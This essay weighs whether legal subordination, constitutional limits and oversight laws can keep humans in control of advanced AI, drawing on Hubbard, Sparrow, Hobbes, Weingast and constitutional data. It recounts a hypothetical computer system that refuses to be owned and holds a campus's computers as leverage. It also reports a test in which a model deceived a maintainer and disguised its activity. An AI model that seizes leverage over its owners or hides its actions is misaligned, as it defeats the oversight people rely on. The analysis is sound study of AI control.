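# Can Legal Rights and Constitutional Limits Keep Humans in Control of Advanced Machines?

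## What would it mean for humans to keep dominion over machines?

Humans keep dominion over machines if they own them and have final authority over them, both in law and in practice. Today hardly anyone disputes that they do. People and companies own computers, robots and programs, may sell them or switch them off, and are held responsible for much of the harm they cause. Since the 1980s, lawyers and political philosophers have asked whether this arrangement could survive the arrival of machines that equal or surpass humans, and what legal rights, constitutions and other rules could do to preserve it.

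F. Patrick Hubbard, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, poses this question through a story in *Do Androids Dream?* (2011). Everyone on a campus tries to use a computer and finds a message from University Computer System. The system says it is now a person, because it is an individual self that wants to live by its own plan, and it refuses to be property. It offers 70% of its computing capacity for the university's tasks in exchange for power and upkeep. Until the two sides agree, desktops will work only if their users disconnect them from the internet. No hacker wrote the message. Shutting the system down would be difficult and costly, and it would also be useless because the system appears to have merged with large systems on other campuses, in government offices and in major businesses.

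Hubbard finds two claims in the message: that the machine has whatever capacities make humans persons, and that it therefore has the right to own itself and not be owned by anyone else.

These claims conflict with an old belief that people rightly rule everything else on earth, which Hubbard traces from scripture into modern political philosophy. In Genesis, God makes humans in his own image and gives them dominion over every living thing. John Locke, writing in 1690, accepted this grant of dominion and built a theory of persons on it. He argued that each human has "a property in his own person" and so a right to the fruits of his labour, and that humans are equals because they are born to the same faculties. He defined a person as a thinking being that can recognise itself as the same thinking thing at different times and places. John Rawls, a twentieth-century liberal philosopher, did not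 rely on Genesis. He described a person as someone whose life follows a plan. In his view, animals have no such plan and no sense of justice, so although cruelty to them is wrong, human use of them raises no question of justice.

The conclusion barely changes from Genesis to Rawls, but the reason for it does, and the reason matters once the rival is a machine. A gift from God to humankind shuts machines out permanently. A title that rests on capacities shuts out only what lacks them, and University Computer System, with its talk of a self and a plan for its life, is in effect applying under Rawls's rules. (Locke's theory also hands the university a reply, since a machine is the fruit of somebody's labour.)

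### Persons, rights and control

A legal person is an entity that can hold rights and duties in its own name. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Simon Chesterman (2026) notes that nearly all legal systems recognise two kinds: natural persons, who qualify by being human, and juridical persons, which the law creates. Companies are the usual example of the second, but states have also given this status to temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the whole ecosystem of Ecuador. Lawmakers may do so for instrumental reasons, because it is convenient for a company to own property and face lawsuits, or for inherent ones, because they think the entity deserves it. Chesterman thinks most legal systems could make an AI system a legal person, but that none has to and, for now, none should.

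Being a legal person is different from being able to act in law. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Willem Fourie, 2026) gives the example of newborns, who are legal persons but cannot create rights and duties through their own actions the way an adult can by signing a contract. Software is almost the reverse, in that it acts without being a legal person. Programs already conclude trades and negotiate contracts, as Chesterman points out, and the law treats their acts as those of the people or firms that use them.

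*Robots and Rights* (2021), by Wolfgang Schröder, uses the scheme of the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who in 1913 divided legal rights into four elements. A robot's owner has a privilege, the liberty to use the robot as she pleases, and a claim, which gives others a duty not to interfere. She also has a power to waive that claim, for instance by lending the robot out, and an immunity, so nobody else can waive the claim for her. Legal subordination, the present status of machines, gives all four elements to humans and none to the robot. A constitutional limit is a rule that ordinary laws and officials may not override and that is harder to change than ordinary law. In Hohfeld's terms, it creates an immunity. If a constitution reserves criminal trials to human judges, for example, the legislature has no power to give them to a machine by ordinary vote.

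All of this describes what people may do, but making others comply requires enforcement by courts that give judgment, officials who seize property and technicians who cut the power. Chesterman notes that licences, liability and sanctions all assume a state that can compel obedience. A machine far more capable than its regulators might foresee and block their attempts to restrain it, or manipulate people into furthering its goals.

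In Hubbard's story, humans lose control of a machine and almost all of its benefits without any change in the law. Formal control is what the law says humans may order, stop or own, and effective control is what they can in fact order, stop or correct. Both are distinct from the share of the machine's output that humans get. On the day of the message, the university has as much formal control as it ever had, since it still owns the hardware and its managers may lawfully unplug it. It has no effective control, because unplugging the hardware would achieve nothing. Its share of the benefits has dropped from everything to almost nothing, and will rise to 70% if it accepts the offer. Accepting would not restore any control, and nothing in the story prevents a second message with a lower figure.

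Giving great power to someone else need not mean losing dominion. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) makes a comparison with an independent central bank, which sets policy without taking orders from legislators. Legislators can still change the bank's mandate, and occasionally they do. The bank remains subordinate because they can use this override in practice, and a formal override they couldn't use would not be enough.

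### Why a kind master is still a master

Republicanism, a philosophical tradition unrelated to the American party, holds that humans would need significant effective control over machines even if the machines treated them well and seldom interfered with them. Its idea of freedom has become the main standard by which philosophers judge life under superior machines.

The rival idea is negative liberty, made famous by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, which holds that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* applies it to a slave whose master happens to be well-meaning and mostly leaves him alone. On Berlin's view, that slave has a good deal of freedom, and he gains more over the years as he learns to read his master's moods and stay on his good side. Republicans find this absurd. They make a similar point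 about a colony whose imperial ruler neglects it. If the colonists win independence and their new government passes more laws than the empire did, negative liberty implies that they have become less free.

Philip Pettit, who has done most to develop the republican alternative, calls it freedom as non-domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make, whether or not it ever does. Pettit (2024) explains the difference in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* by extending an image of Berlin's. Berlin wanted every door in front of a person to be open. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut one at will, because a person who walks through with the doorkeeper's permission is still under the doorkeeper's control. Such control also changes behaviour without any interference. *Digital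 Domination* (2025) gives the example of a slave who expects his master to step in and so fits his conduct to the master's interests beforehand.

Republicans disagree about what makes power arbitrary. Some hold that power stops being arbitrary when effective rules known to everyone reliably control it, and others that the people subject to it must control it themselves. Neither group equates arbitrary power with random power or objects to all discretion. The Stanford Encyclopedia recounts Pettit's example of the second view, in which Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can now frustrate her wishes, but he does not dominate her because he answers to her for how he does it. By the same reasoning, whether a powerful machine dominates people depends on whether they can hold it to the terms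 on which they gave it power.

Robert Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that humanity would be enslaved to a superintelligence even if it were completely friendly and went on caring about human interests. A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every field. Sparrow starts from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that, if people were lucky, computers that had taken control "might decide to keep us as pets". Many researchers who worry about such a future are working on making AI friendly in this sense.

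Sparrow argues that people ruled by a friendly AI would be unfree even if it interfered only for their good, just as the subjects of a benevolent dictator are unfree. He sees some merit in the suggestion that the AI could instead act as an executive, asking people what they want and carrying it out. But he objects that a government respects its citizens' liberty only if it is "hostage to reason", which means that it must listen to them and that they can check it if they remain unconvinced, in the last resort by overthrowing it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power, in which case people would have no such check. Even if the machine never wanted to harm people, they would be unfree because it could harm them if it did want to. They would remain free only if it were unable to act against their interests. Sparrow doubts that anyone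 could build such a limit into a superintelligence, and adds that making its motives permanent would also make any mistake in them permanent. He concludes that anyone who takes superintelligence seriously should reconsider AI research altogether.

The argument depends on an assumption about capability that Sparrow does not defend, and he admits that he struggles to form an opinion on whether superintelligence is coming. If people kept some working means of stopping or correcting the machine, its intelligence alone would not make it their master, so effective control is the thing to protect. The Stanford Encyclopedia remarks that the republican aim is to make a master less of a master, which is different from making him a better person. Training an AI to be kind is an attempt to do the latter. However, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* warns that the usual republican remedies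 of narrower mandates, better oversight and new officials cannot work where the capability gap itself is the source of the power. Pettit also did not design his account of how citizens contest power for opponents who radically outperform them.

Hubbard compared people to pets twelve years before Sparrow, though only as a question. He imagined a self-aware megacomputer that supplied people's goods and protected them from risk out of concern for their limitations. He asked whether those people would be like humans today or "semi-autonomous pets", like a family dog free to come and go within a large house and yard. He also asked which status people should prefer, and did not assume the answer.

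### Might protection be good enough?

Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, has said that people want to be the family pet and be taken care of all the time. The republican case cannot rest on predicting that they would soon grow discontented, because a contented pet would still not be free. Berlin noticed that if freedom meant getting what one wants, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison.

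Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, offers a more careful defence, accepting that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but denying that this settles whether they should want one. He points out that Sparrow's reasoning applies equally to God. An all-powerful and perfectly good being could also interfere at will, and nobody could overthrow it or face it as an equal. Anyone who would welcome God's existence must therefore think that some domination is acceptable.

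Luck then describes two futures in which a humanity corrupted by luxury decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its comfort. In one, the AI cannot act against human interests, and the slaughter goes ahead. In the other, the AI can act against them and stops the slaughter. Luck judges the second future better and concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", with as much freedom as is compatible with a dominator that interferes only when interference is right. In support, he cites Anca Gheaus's argument that adequate care and intimacy would be impossible if parents had no arbitrary power over their children.

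Luck's story of the aliens doesn't fully support his argument, because the intervention benefits third parties and, as he concedes, does not serve humanity's interests as humanity sees them at the time. It shows that stopping an atrocity can justify dominating those who would commit it, which few republicans would deny. It doesn't settle whether protecting people can justify dominating them. Parenthood is a closer analogy, but the Stanford Encyclopedia argues that a relationship can be valuable as a whole without being valuable in every part, and that children's rights improved family life precisely by reducing parental power. Children also become as capable as adults, but nobody expects people to become as capable as a superintelligence.

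Luck's reply holds up only in its claim that non-domination is one good among several. Republican theorists disagree about how much weight it deserves, and someone facing starvation or extinction might reasonably trade it away. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. The trade would still depend on the machine's motives staying good, and nobody could correct them if they changed. Luck says he is not particularly confident that a real superintelligence would be the right kind of dominator.

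### Speciesism or prudence

The republican standard can also be applied to human power over AI. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a study of human override, acknowledges that a veto people may use on an AI at any time and for any reason is itself arbitrary discretion. If the AI were the kind of subject that non-domination protects, the same premise would condemn the veto. The study leaves this problem unresolved, but anyone who wants humans to remain in control has to say whether that wish is more than a preference for their own species.

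Hubbard's answer depends on whether the machine already exists. Speciesism usually means drawing arbitrary lines between existing species, so declining to create a competitor is harder to condemn. Philosophers have struggled to establish duties even to future humans, and Hubbard wonders whether a species might have a "natural Darwinian privilege" to protect its position, at least as an equal in shared dominance. But liberal societies reserve personhood for humans on the ground that only humans have the capacities for it, and they lose that justification if they deny personhood to an existing machine with the same capacities. Hubbard would therefore grant self-ownership to any artefact that can engage in complex thought and communication, has a sense of itself and a concern for its own plan of life, and can live in a community with others on the basis of at least mutual self-interest. He allows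 that there could be a very good reason to refuse, but thinks that whether a refusal would hold depends on which side has more power.

The test would be awkward to apply. Hubbard warns that people may set the bar so high that no human could clear it, or so low that a machine could clear it with a charming voice; they already respond to robotic dogs much as they do to real ones. Chesterman thinks the greater danger at present is being too generous to machines. He finds no evidence of consciousness in any existing system, and he worries that comparing software with enslaved people trivialises what emancipation achieved. If he is right about today's systems, keeping them subordinate wrongs nobody, and prudence is reason enough to do it. On Hubbard's account, that defence would weaken once a machine passed the test, which might be just when people most wanted to use the defence.

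### The debate and its instruments

The political scientist Sam Lehman-Wilzig opened the legal discussion in 1981 by reviewing the categories an intelligent machine might fall into, including product, slave and agent. In 1988 Phil McNally and Sohail Inayatullah, planners in Hawaii's court system, argued that robots might one day hold rights. Lawrence Solum brought the question into mainstream legal scholarship in 1992 by asking whether an AI could serve as a trustee and whether it could claim constitutional rights. Hubbard's article followed in 2011, and in 2019 R. George Wright considered the constitutional rights of advanced robots alongside those of humans. Opinion was sharply split by then. Schröder quotes the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who in 2017 called talk of robot rights "distracting and irresponsible". More recent writers often start from human safety. The forum essay *Consider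 granting AIs freedom* contrasts containing AI agents with bringing them into the legal system, and work from 2025 and 2026 on domination, override and legal personality addresses the same concern about who would be in control.

By late 2026, AI agents carry out long tasks on computer systems without a person directing each step, and they sometimes take steps that nobody asked for. Fourie recounts a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5, a model Anthropic had not yet released, created several fake identities, tried to trick a software maintainer into approving malicious code and, when challenged, altered its earlier activity to look harmless.

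Scholars and lawmakers have proposed several ways to keep humans in charge of advanced machines. Legal subordination would keep machines as property with no rights against anyone. Limited private law rights would let machines make contracts, own property and sue for harm, so that they have something to lose by breaking the peace. Human oversight laws require a person to monitor, review or be able to stop an automated system, and related rules give people a right to have a human decide their case. Constitutional limits could bar legislatures and officials from handing certain public powers to machines. Engineers could also build law-following AI, which would refuse illegal actions even when its owner ordered them. All but the last are written rules, which need someone willing and able to enforce them against parties that would gain by ignoring them.

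## When do written limits bind those who hold power?

In *Leviathan* (1651), written after years of civil war in England, Thomas Hobbes argued that promises are worthless unless somebody can punish the people who break them. His remedy was a sovereign strong enough to frighten everybody into keeping their agreements. But nobody can punish the sovereign. Hobbes concluded that "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound" (quoted in Daryl Levinson's *Parchment and Politics*, 2011), because a ruler who can repeal laws can repeal the ones that trouble him.

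Presidents who command armies leave office when their terms end, and popular majorities put up with court rulings they detest. These cases seem to count against Hobbes, whose view implies that a constitutional limit on a machine stronger than its makers, or on a person who commanded such machines, would fail as soon as it mattered. Levinson, a law professor at New York University, complains that constitutional lawyers have asked for generations whether constitutional limits are legitimate but have hardly asked why powerful people comply with them.

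In *Federalist 48* (1788), James Madison, who did much to design the United States Constitution, asked whether it would be enough to mark the boundaries between legislature, executive and courts precisely and "trust to these parchment barriers against the encroaching spirit of power". He thought it would not. Later that year he wrote to Thomas Jefferson that real power in America lay with the majority. He added that if a rebellion alarmed both the public and the government, no written prohibition would keep them from suspending habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a court examine his detention. President Abraham Lincoln suspended it during the Civil War.

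Madison's solution was to give power to people who would have their own reasons for defending the limits. Levinson points out that this requires officials whose interests stay aligned with the limits and an arrangement of offices that can survive its opponents. Madison explained neither, and the arrangement was soon under threat. In 1801 the outgoing Federalist Party tried to entrench itself in the courts. Jefferson's victorious Republicans repealed the statute it had used, began impeaching Federalist judges and cowed the Supreme Court. Saying that courts will enforce the constitution therefore does not answer Hobbes. Levinson borrows a question from the legal scholar Matthew Stephenson, who asks why "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels".

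### The people who hold the sword

Rulers rarely enforce their own orders. A president who wants her critics in prison needs police to arrest them, jailers to hold them and clerks to pay the police and jailers. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart built his account of law around such officials in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He rejected the view that laws are orders backed by threats, since a gunman robbing a bank gives those too. In Hart's account, a legal system exists when ordinary people mostly obey its rules, for whatever reason, and officials accept a common set of rules about what counts as law and who may make it. Officials who accept a rule, rather than merely fear the penalty for breaking it, use it as a standard for their own conduct and criticise colleagues who depart from it.

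This gives a first answer to Hobbes. Soldiers obey the president because they accept the rules that make her president, and the same rules set the day her term ends. If she orders them to keep her in office after that day, she is relying on a title the rules no longer give her. They may still obey her, but they now have to decide for themselves whether to do so.

Hart did not claim that this protects everybody. He acknowledged that in an extreme case only the officials might accept the rules, while everyone else merely obeyed. He wrote that such a society might be "deplorably sheeplike" and that the sheep might end in the slaughterhouse.

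He also said little about why officials go on accepting a rule when it works against their interests. They may think it right. The law professor Josh Chafetz, replying to Levinson, argues that people are committed to constitutions partly because they feel morally obliged to be ruled by what their community has decided. Chafetz traces the idea to Aristotle and finds it influential among the American founders. Levinson doubts that conscience is enough, because a person who wants to do right may think some other goal matters more than the law, as Lincoln did about saving the Union, so he looks for reasons of self-interest. The two explanations support each other, since an official who would refuse an unlawful order only if others did too has more reason to refuse if she knows that some of her colleagues will do so on principle.

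### A game of resistance

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the Stanford political scientist Barry Weingast treats enforcing rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler can survive the anger of one group but not of every group at once, so he keeps to a limit when he expects the groups to resist a breach together. The limit is then self-enforcing, because respecting it serves his own interests.

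A small game with invented numbers illustrates the idea. A ruler has broken a limit, and two groups, A and B, must each decide whether to resist or acquiesce without knowing what the other will do. If both acquiesce, the breach stands and each loses 3. If both resist, they defeat the ruler and each loses 1. If only one resists, it fails and is punished, so it loses 4, while the group that acquiesced loses 3. Each cell gives A's result first.

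| | B acquiesces | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| **A acquiesces** | −3, −3 | −3, −4 |
| **A resists** | −4, −3 | −1, −1 |

The game has two equilibria in which each group chooses one course outright and neither can do better by changing its own choice alone. If both resist, a group that switches to acquiescing lowers its payoff from −1 to −3. If both acquiesce, a group that resists alone lowers its payoff from −3 to −4. Both groups prefer the equilibrium in which they resist, but they can get stuck acquiescing as long as each expects the other to acquiesce.

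Let p be the probability A assigns to B resisting. If A resists, it gets −1 with probability p and −4 otherwise, which averages 3p − 4. If A acquiesces, it gets −3 for certain. Resisting is therefore the better choice for A if p is greater than one third.

A written rule can raise p without changing any of the payoffs. Without a text, the groups may disagree about what counts as an abuse, since an arrest that looks like tyranny to one may look like routine policing to the other. A clause that ends the ruler's term on a fixed date gives both groups the same test, and each knows that the other can apply it. If the clause raises p above one third for both groups, both will resist a ruler who overstays. A ruler who foresees this leaves on time, so observers never see the resistance that would have enforced the rule.

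But the ruler can deter resistance by harshly punishing any group that resists alone. If a group that resists alone loses 10 instead of 4, each group must be more than 78% sure that the other will join in before it resists. He can also harm only one group and leave the other alone or buy it off. Weingast thinks citizens find this kind of asymmetry hard to resolve without help. The unharmed group then has little reason to act unless it expects to need the other's help later. Levinson finds this kind of reciprocity behind many working constitutions. A party in government tolerates its rivals' speech because it expects to be in opposition one day. Such bargains last as long as the parties expect to keep dealing with each other and value the later gains highly enough.

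*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) shows that coordination can in principle support law without a state. Its model has one seller and two buyers, neither of whom cares what happens to the other. The seller can cut costs in ways that may cheat a buyer. A one-period boycott by both buyers hurts the seller more than a two-period boycott by one, because the seller gives less weight to later losses. But the buyers judge performance by different private standards, so to boycott together they need an institution that classifies conduct as wrongful or not. This could be a court, a merchant guild or village elders, and it needs no enforcement power.

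Boycotting still costs money, and a buyer who hasn't been cheated might prefer to go on trading. In the model, she joins the boycott because everyone would otherwise conclude that collective punishment had collapsed, and she wants its protection when she is cheated herself. She can expect that protection only if the classifications are general, stable, impersonal and open to the concerns of different people. Hadfield and Weingast cite medieval Iceland and Gold Rush California as places that apparently kept legal order without a central enforcer. However, a boycott threatens only a seller who needs customers.

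The text has limits as a meeting point. Levinson observes that Americans follow their constitution to the letter on matters such as the minimum age of a president or the number of senators from each state, where most people care more about having an agreed answer than about which answer it is. When the stakes are higher, politicians and judges tend to find the same document open to interpretation. He quotes the scholar David Strauss, who wrote that "the text matters most for the least important questions". The stakes in controlling superhuman machines would be extremely high, so there would be strong pressure to read any limit on the machines loosely.

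If the ruler replaces his soldiers and clerks with machines that carry out any order, strikes and refusals no longer stop him. Even if both groups resist, they fail, and each is left with −4.

| | B acquiesces | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| **A acquiesces** | −3, −3 | −3, −4 |
| **A resists** | −4, −3 | −4, −4 |

Only the payoffs in the bottom right-hand cell have changed, but acquiescence is now dominant: whatever the other group does, each group gets −3 by acquiescing and −4 by resisting. The constitution may be as clear as before, and each group may be certain that the other has seen the breach and is furious, but this gives neither group a reason to act.

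The change would probably be gradual. Let q be the chance that joint resistance succeeds, and suppose each group loses 1 if it succeeds and 4 if it fails. Resisting is then worth 3pq − 4 on average, which beats acquiescence only if pq is greater than one third. If success is certain, a group needs to be just over 33% confident in the other. If the chance of success is 50%, it needs to be about 67% confident. Once the chance falls to one third, no amount of confidence is enough, so on these numbers the written limit stops working even though joint resistance would still succeed one time in three.

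The game treats the machines as tools. Machines with their own goals would be players, with reasons to fight or keep the peace. Law-following AI would restore some of the refusals that the ruler had eliminated.

### How well constitutions have bound human rulers

Theory leaves open how often people manage to coordinate, so researchers have tried to find out by comparing what constitutions promise with what governments do. David Law's *Uganda at 50 and the problem of "sham constitutions"* (I-CONnect, 2012) describes how he and Mila Versteeg looked for such constitutions by scoring countries on three kinds of rights: personal integrity rights such as freedom from torture, civil and political freedoms, and socioeconomic and group rights. Governments that promised a great deal and delivered little scored worst, with Sudan at the bottom and Zimbabwe close behind. The scores are a better measure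 of hypocrisy than of oppression, because a government that promised little could not score very badly, however brutal it was.

Versteeg, a law professor who has read about 700 national constitutions, reports in the University of Virginia's *Do Constitutional Rights Matter?* that 12.3% of countries whose constitutions prohibit torture fully uphold the ban. The share is 22.9% for fair trials and 26.7% for freedom of expression. Even among the 107 democracies that existed in 2011, the data she cites suggest that 40 tortured people frequently and another 41 did so occasionally.

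These percentages show how often governments break their promises, not whether the promises have any effect. A ban on torture that a government sometimes violates might still spare many people. Chilton and Versteeg (2016) tested the effects of six political rights in *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* They expected rights that create organisations, such as the rights to form unions and political parties, to do more than rights people exercise as individuals. Their later book used a dataset that Versteeg began by coding constitutions by hand. According to their blog, Summary, Judgment, the dataset covers more than a hundred rights provisions in 194 countries from 1946 to 2016. They also ran surveys in Turkey and the United States and did case studies in Tunisia, Myanmar, Russia and Poland.

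The results fit the coordination theory fairly well. In *Our theory on how rights matter in a nutshell*, Chilton and Versteeg report that the rights to unionise and to form parties and freedom of religion are associated with better outcomes, while free speech, the prohibition of torture, freedom of movement and the rights to education and healthcare are not. A church or a union has members, money, lawyers and an interest in its own survival, so it can organise resistance that scattered individuals cannot. Versteeg gives the example of Russia, where free speech declined almost immediately after the fall of the Soviet Union, but religious groups that invoked the constitution held off comprehensive restrictions on religion until 2016. In her account, such organisations can restrain even autocrats who face no independent courts.

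Countries do not adopt rights at random, and no dataset of this kind can fully remove that weakness in the evidence. A country with powerful unions may write the right to unionise into its constitution because the unions are powerful, and they might have defended themselves as well without it. *Empirical constitutional studies*, a review of the book, regards examining as many countries as possible as the best way to find out whether rights are effective. That reduces the danger of generalising from a few similar cases, but it doesn't settle whether the right or the unions' power came first. The Russian history is useful here because it shows the organisations using the text.

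Adding more rights may do harm. Chilton and Versteeg (2025), in *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, argue that a long list of rights gives governments excuses to ignore the ones they dislike. They examine the idea with a survey experiment during a constitutional referendum in Chile and with cross-country data from 1946 to 2018. If they are right, anyone drafting limits on machines should prefer a few that people will defend.

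Constitutions are also often short-lived. Using historical data from around the world, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that only about half last more than nineteen years. By coincidence, Jefferson had proposed nineteen years as the proper term, so that no generation would live under rules made by the dead. Elkins and colleagues found that social and political crises endanger constitutions, but that good design lowers the risk considerably. They also found that constitutions last longer if they are detailed, include many groups in the bargain and are reasonably easy to amend.

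A constitution's longevity does not prove that it binds anyone. Rulers may leave it in place because they ignore it, and a rule may survive because nobody wants to break it; Levinson gives the example of laws against murder. He also warns that old rules become harder to change even as they stop serving their purpose, because parties and interest groups have organized around them. This is a problem for limits on machines, since a clause drafted for the systems of 2026 might be obsolete within a few years. But if legislators could easily update the clause, they could also easily remove it.

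### From human rulers to machines

Every government in these datasets, whether rich or poor, democratic or murderous, needed people to carry rifles, collect taxes and keep records. No country has had a ruler who could do without people, so the data can't show what would happen to constitutional rights under one. The data are still some guide to the officials and companies that control advanced AI today, because they depend on staff, suppliers, customers and courts. They would be a much weaker guide to a ruler whose police and civil service were mostly machines, and almost no guide to a machine that ruled by itself.

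Hobbes and Hart both noticed that their theories rested on a fact about human bodies. In Hobbes's state of nature, the weakest person is strong enough to kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others. Hart called this "approximate equality" and thought it helped to explain why societies have law at all. No individual is so much more powerful than the rest that he can dominate them for long without cooperation, and even the strongest man has to sleep. Hart regarded this as a fact that could have been otherwise. A machine doesn't need to sleep, and copies of it could do the work for which a tyrant needs followers.

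How far the powerful party can manage alone matters most. Levinson notes that the prospects of a group that walks out of a constitutional bargain depend on its size, its economic or military power and its capacity for independence. The computer system in Hubbard's story is large and powerful but not very independent, since it still needs its hosts for electricity and upkeep. A single campus that cut off the electricity would be resisting alone, but if all the host institutions did so on the same day, they might win. An advance agreement on which conduct by the machine would trigger a joint shutdown could do for them what a fixed term of office does for citizens. The agreement would be worthless if the system had its own power stations and repair robots.

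A written limit is likely to bind a powerful actor, human or machine, if people can see when the actor breaks it, if those who would enforce it can coordinate, and if the actor needs their cooperation.

Human leaders have already learned to work around the first condition. Versteeg describes presidents in Russia and Mexico who curbed free speech by buying up broadcasters' airtime or whole stations, which violated no identifiable clause. Machines might make breaches even harder to see, because they would replace the clerks who could leak a memo, and because a system may hide evidence of what it did, as Mythos 5 did in the British test. A limit that inspectors can check, such as a rule that a named official must sign every detention order, is easier for people to rally around than a promise that machines will remain under "appropriate" control.

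Citizens might use AI to detect abuses and coordinate a response, but a government might use the same tools to find the organisers first. The record of unions and churches suggests that it matters a good deal whether organisations with their own members and money already exist before a government breaches its limits.

A ruler's need for people's cooperation is the hardest condition to create by law. A constitution can require human soldiers, judges and clerks in certain posts, and while people fill those posts a ruler has to reckon with their refusal. But that requirement is itself a written limit. It has to hold against governments that would find machines cheaper and more obedient, and people can enforce it only while the government still depends on them enough for their refusal to matter.

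## Does denying machines legal rights keep them under control?

Under legal subordination, a firm that owns an AI system may copy, retrain, rent out or delete it, as it may with a spreadsheet, and the system has no legal claim against the firm for doing so. Chesterman compares software that makes contracts to a pen, whose mistakes bind the person writing with it. Statutes modelled on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most American states have adopted, make contracts formed by software valid but do not make the software a legal person.

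Continuing to deny machines legal rights requires no new institution, so it is the easiest of the proposed ways to keep humans in charge. Its defenders make a good case that it keeps people responsible for what their machines do, but it is harder to show that it keeps the machines under effective control.

### The case for ownership

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson defended this position in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). She used "slaves" to mean servants that people own. She argued that people remain responsible for a robot because its designers choose whether it has goals and what those goals are. In her view, treating a robot as a friend or a peer obscures that responsibility and diverts care that humans need from one another. She advised against building robots to which people would owe anything.

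In 2017 Bryson and two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, extended the argument to legal personality, warning that people could use artificial persons to escape liability. Chesterman, who draws on their article, imagines a self-driving car that is a legal person. After a crash the manufacturer could argue that the car should pay, and the victim would win a judgment against a defendant that owns nothing. Courts already have to look behind companies that people use to commit fraud. If they looked behind artificial persons, they would find engineers who had built autonomy into a product and then disclaimed control of it. Chesterman would rather make code traceable, impose strict duties of oversight and require financial security against possible harm.

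The example of the penniless car is mainly an argument against careless drafting, since a legislature that made the car a person could also require it to carry insurance. Bryson's premise about design is less plausible now, because developers train AI systems instead of writing out their goals, and the conduct of Mythos 5 in the British test suggests that they do not always get what they intended. Advice not to build a machine that cares about its own future would come too late if one emerged by accident.

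### A test for self-ownership

Hubbard wrote his test of thought, selfhood and community for that situation. He judges all three by behaviour, which lets him avoid the question of what consciousness is.

Selfhood requires a plan of life, which excludes much software. A thermostat works to reach a set temperature but doesn't care whether it does, and Hubbard regarded the robots of 2011 as elaborate thermostats. To qualify as a self, a machine must care about its survival and about some purpose beyond survival. Hubbard would accept a purpose as narrow as that of a man Rawls imagined, who solves mathematical problems for a living and takes his pleasure in counting the blades of grass in geometrically shaped lawns. Hubbard doesn't require the machine to feel jealousy, rage or despair.

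He also sets a low bar for community. The machine must understand what people want from an arrangement and be able to keep its side out of self-interest, but it doesn't need a sense of justice or sympathy for people. Hubbard borrows Rawls's term *modus vivendi* for such an arrangement, which lasts as long as neither side sees an advantage in upsetting it. He thinks states deal with one another on this basis under international law, and that many political communities have no better basis.

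A machine could therefore pass the test and still be dangerous, because it might behave peacefully only until circumstances changed. The test determines whether a machine has a claim to own itself, not whether people would be safe if it did. The most plausible reason Hubbard finds for overriding that claim is to prevent machines from replacing humans as the dominant species.

But he sees problems with acting on that reason. People who kept such machines as slaves would have to subdue them, and the law would have to settle whether an owner could free one and what its status would then be. Killing them would in effect be genocide. Owners could follow Locke and claim the machine as the fruit of their labour, but children also owe their existence, food and education to other people and incur no legal debt for it. Hubbard concedes that a company that spends millions on a computer, unlike a parent,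 expects a return. He suggests that the machine could repay the cost of making it as an ordinary debt, with the company bearing any amount it could not repay.

Hubbard remarks that any refusal to grant machines legal rights depends on the relative power of people and machines. This is a serious problem for using legal subordination as a means of control, because people would need it most if they became weaker than the machines, when they might no longer be able to enforce it. He also thinks the refusal itself could give machines a reason to seek dominance.

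### Interests, votes and chemical scum

R. George Wright (2019), in *The Constitutional Rights of Advanced Robots (and of Human Beings)*, supposes for the sake of argument that some robots are conscious, and argues that consciousness would not be enough for them to deserve constitutional rights, even with self-awareness and working senses. He says a right-holder also needs both objective and subjectively adopted interests. Objective interests are things that would promote its good, whether or not it knows of them. Subjectively adopted interests are things it cares about in a lasting and non-arbitrary way.

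A forest might be said to have an objective interest in not burning down, but it cannot adopt that interest as its own. A robot might know all about rust and be programmed to raise an umbrella whenever it rains, without caring whether it rusts. For the same reason, a conscious robot that knew somebody was about to shut it down permanently would have no right to stay on if it had no plans or hopes that the shutdown would frustrate. Wright treats interests as necessary for a right but not sufficient, since someone may badly want to win a prize, and benefit from winning it, without having a right to it.

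Hubbard and Wright both treat caring as essential. Hubbard would infer it from behaviour, but Wright warns that a machine might show every outward sign of an inner life without having one. A legislature that followed Wright could keep refusing rights to a machine that had passed Hubbard's test, but it could never be certain that the refusal was right.

Wright's argument against robot rights is strongest on voting, which a robot with the necessary interests would want to do to protect them. People cannot win elections by having children, partly because the children have to wait eighteen years to vote, but a robot might cheaply make millions of copies of itself, all as well qualified as the original. About 155 million people voted in the 2024 American presidential election, so a system that could run 200 million copies with the right to vote would outvote them all. Wright notes that rival robot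 factions might cancel each other out, but each faction would then have a reason to copy itself faster.

A rule of one vote for each family of copies would prevent this. But it would also deny separate votes to copies that had become different individuals through their own experiences, and it would require officials to know which machines were copies of which. Hubbard, who raised the same problem in 2011, thought limits on duplication might be necessary but would be enormously hard to draft and enforce. This problem affects only political rights, however. Companies own property and make contracts without voting, and machines could do the same.

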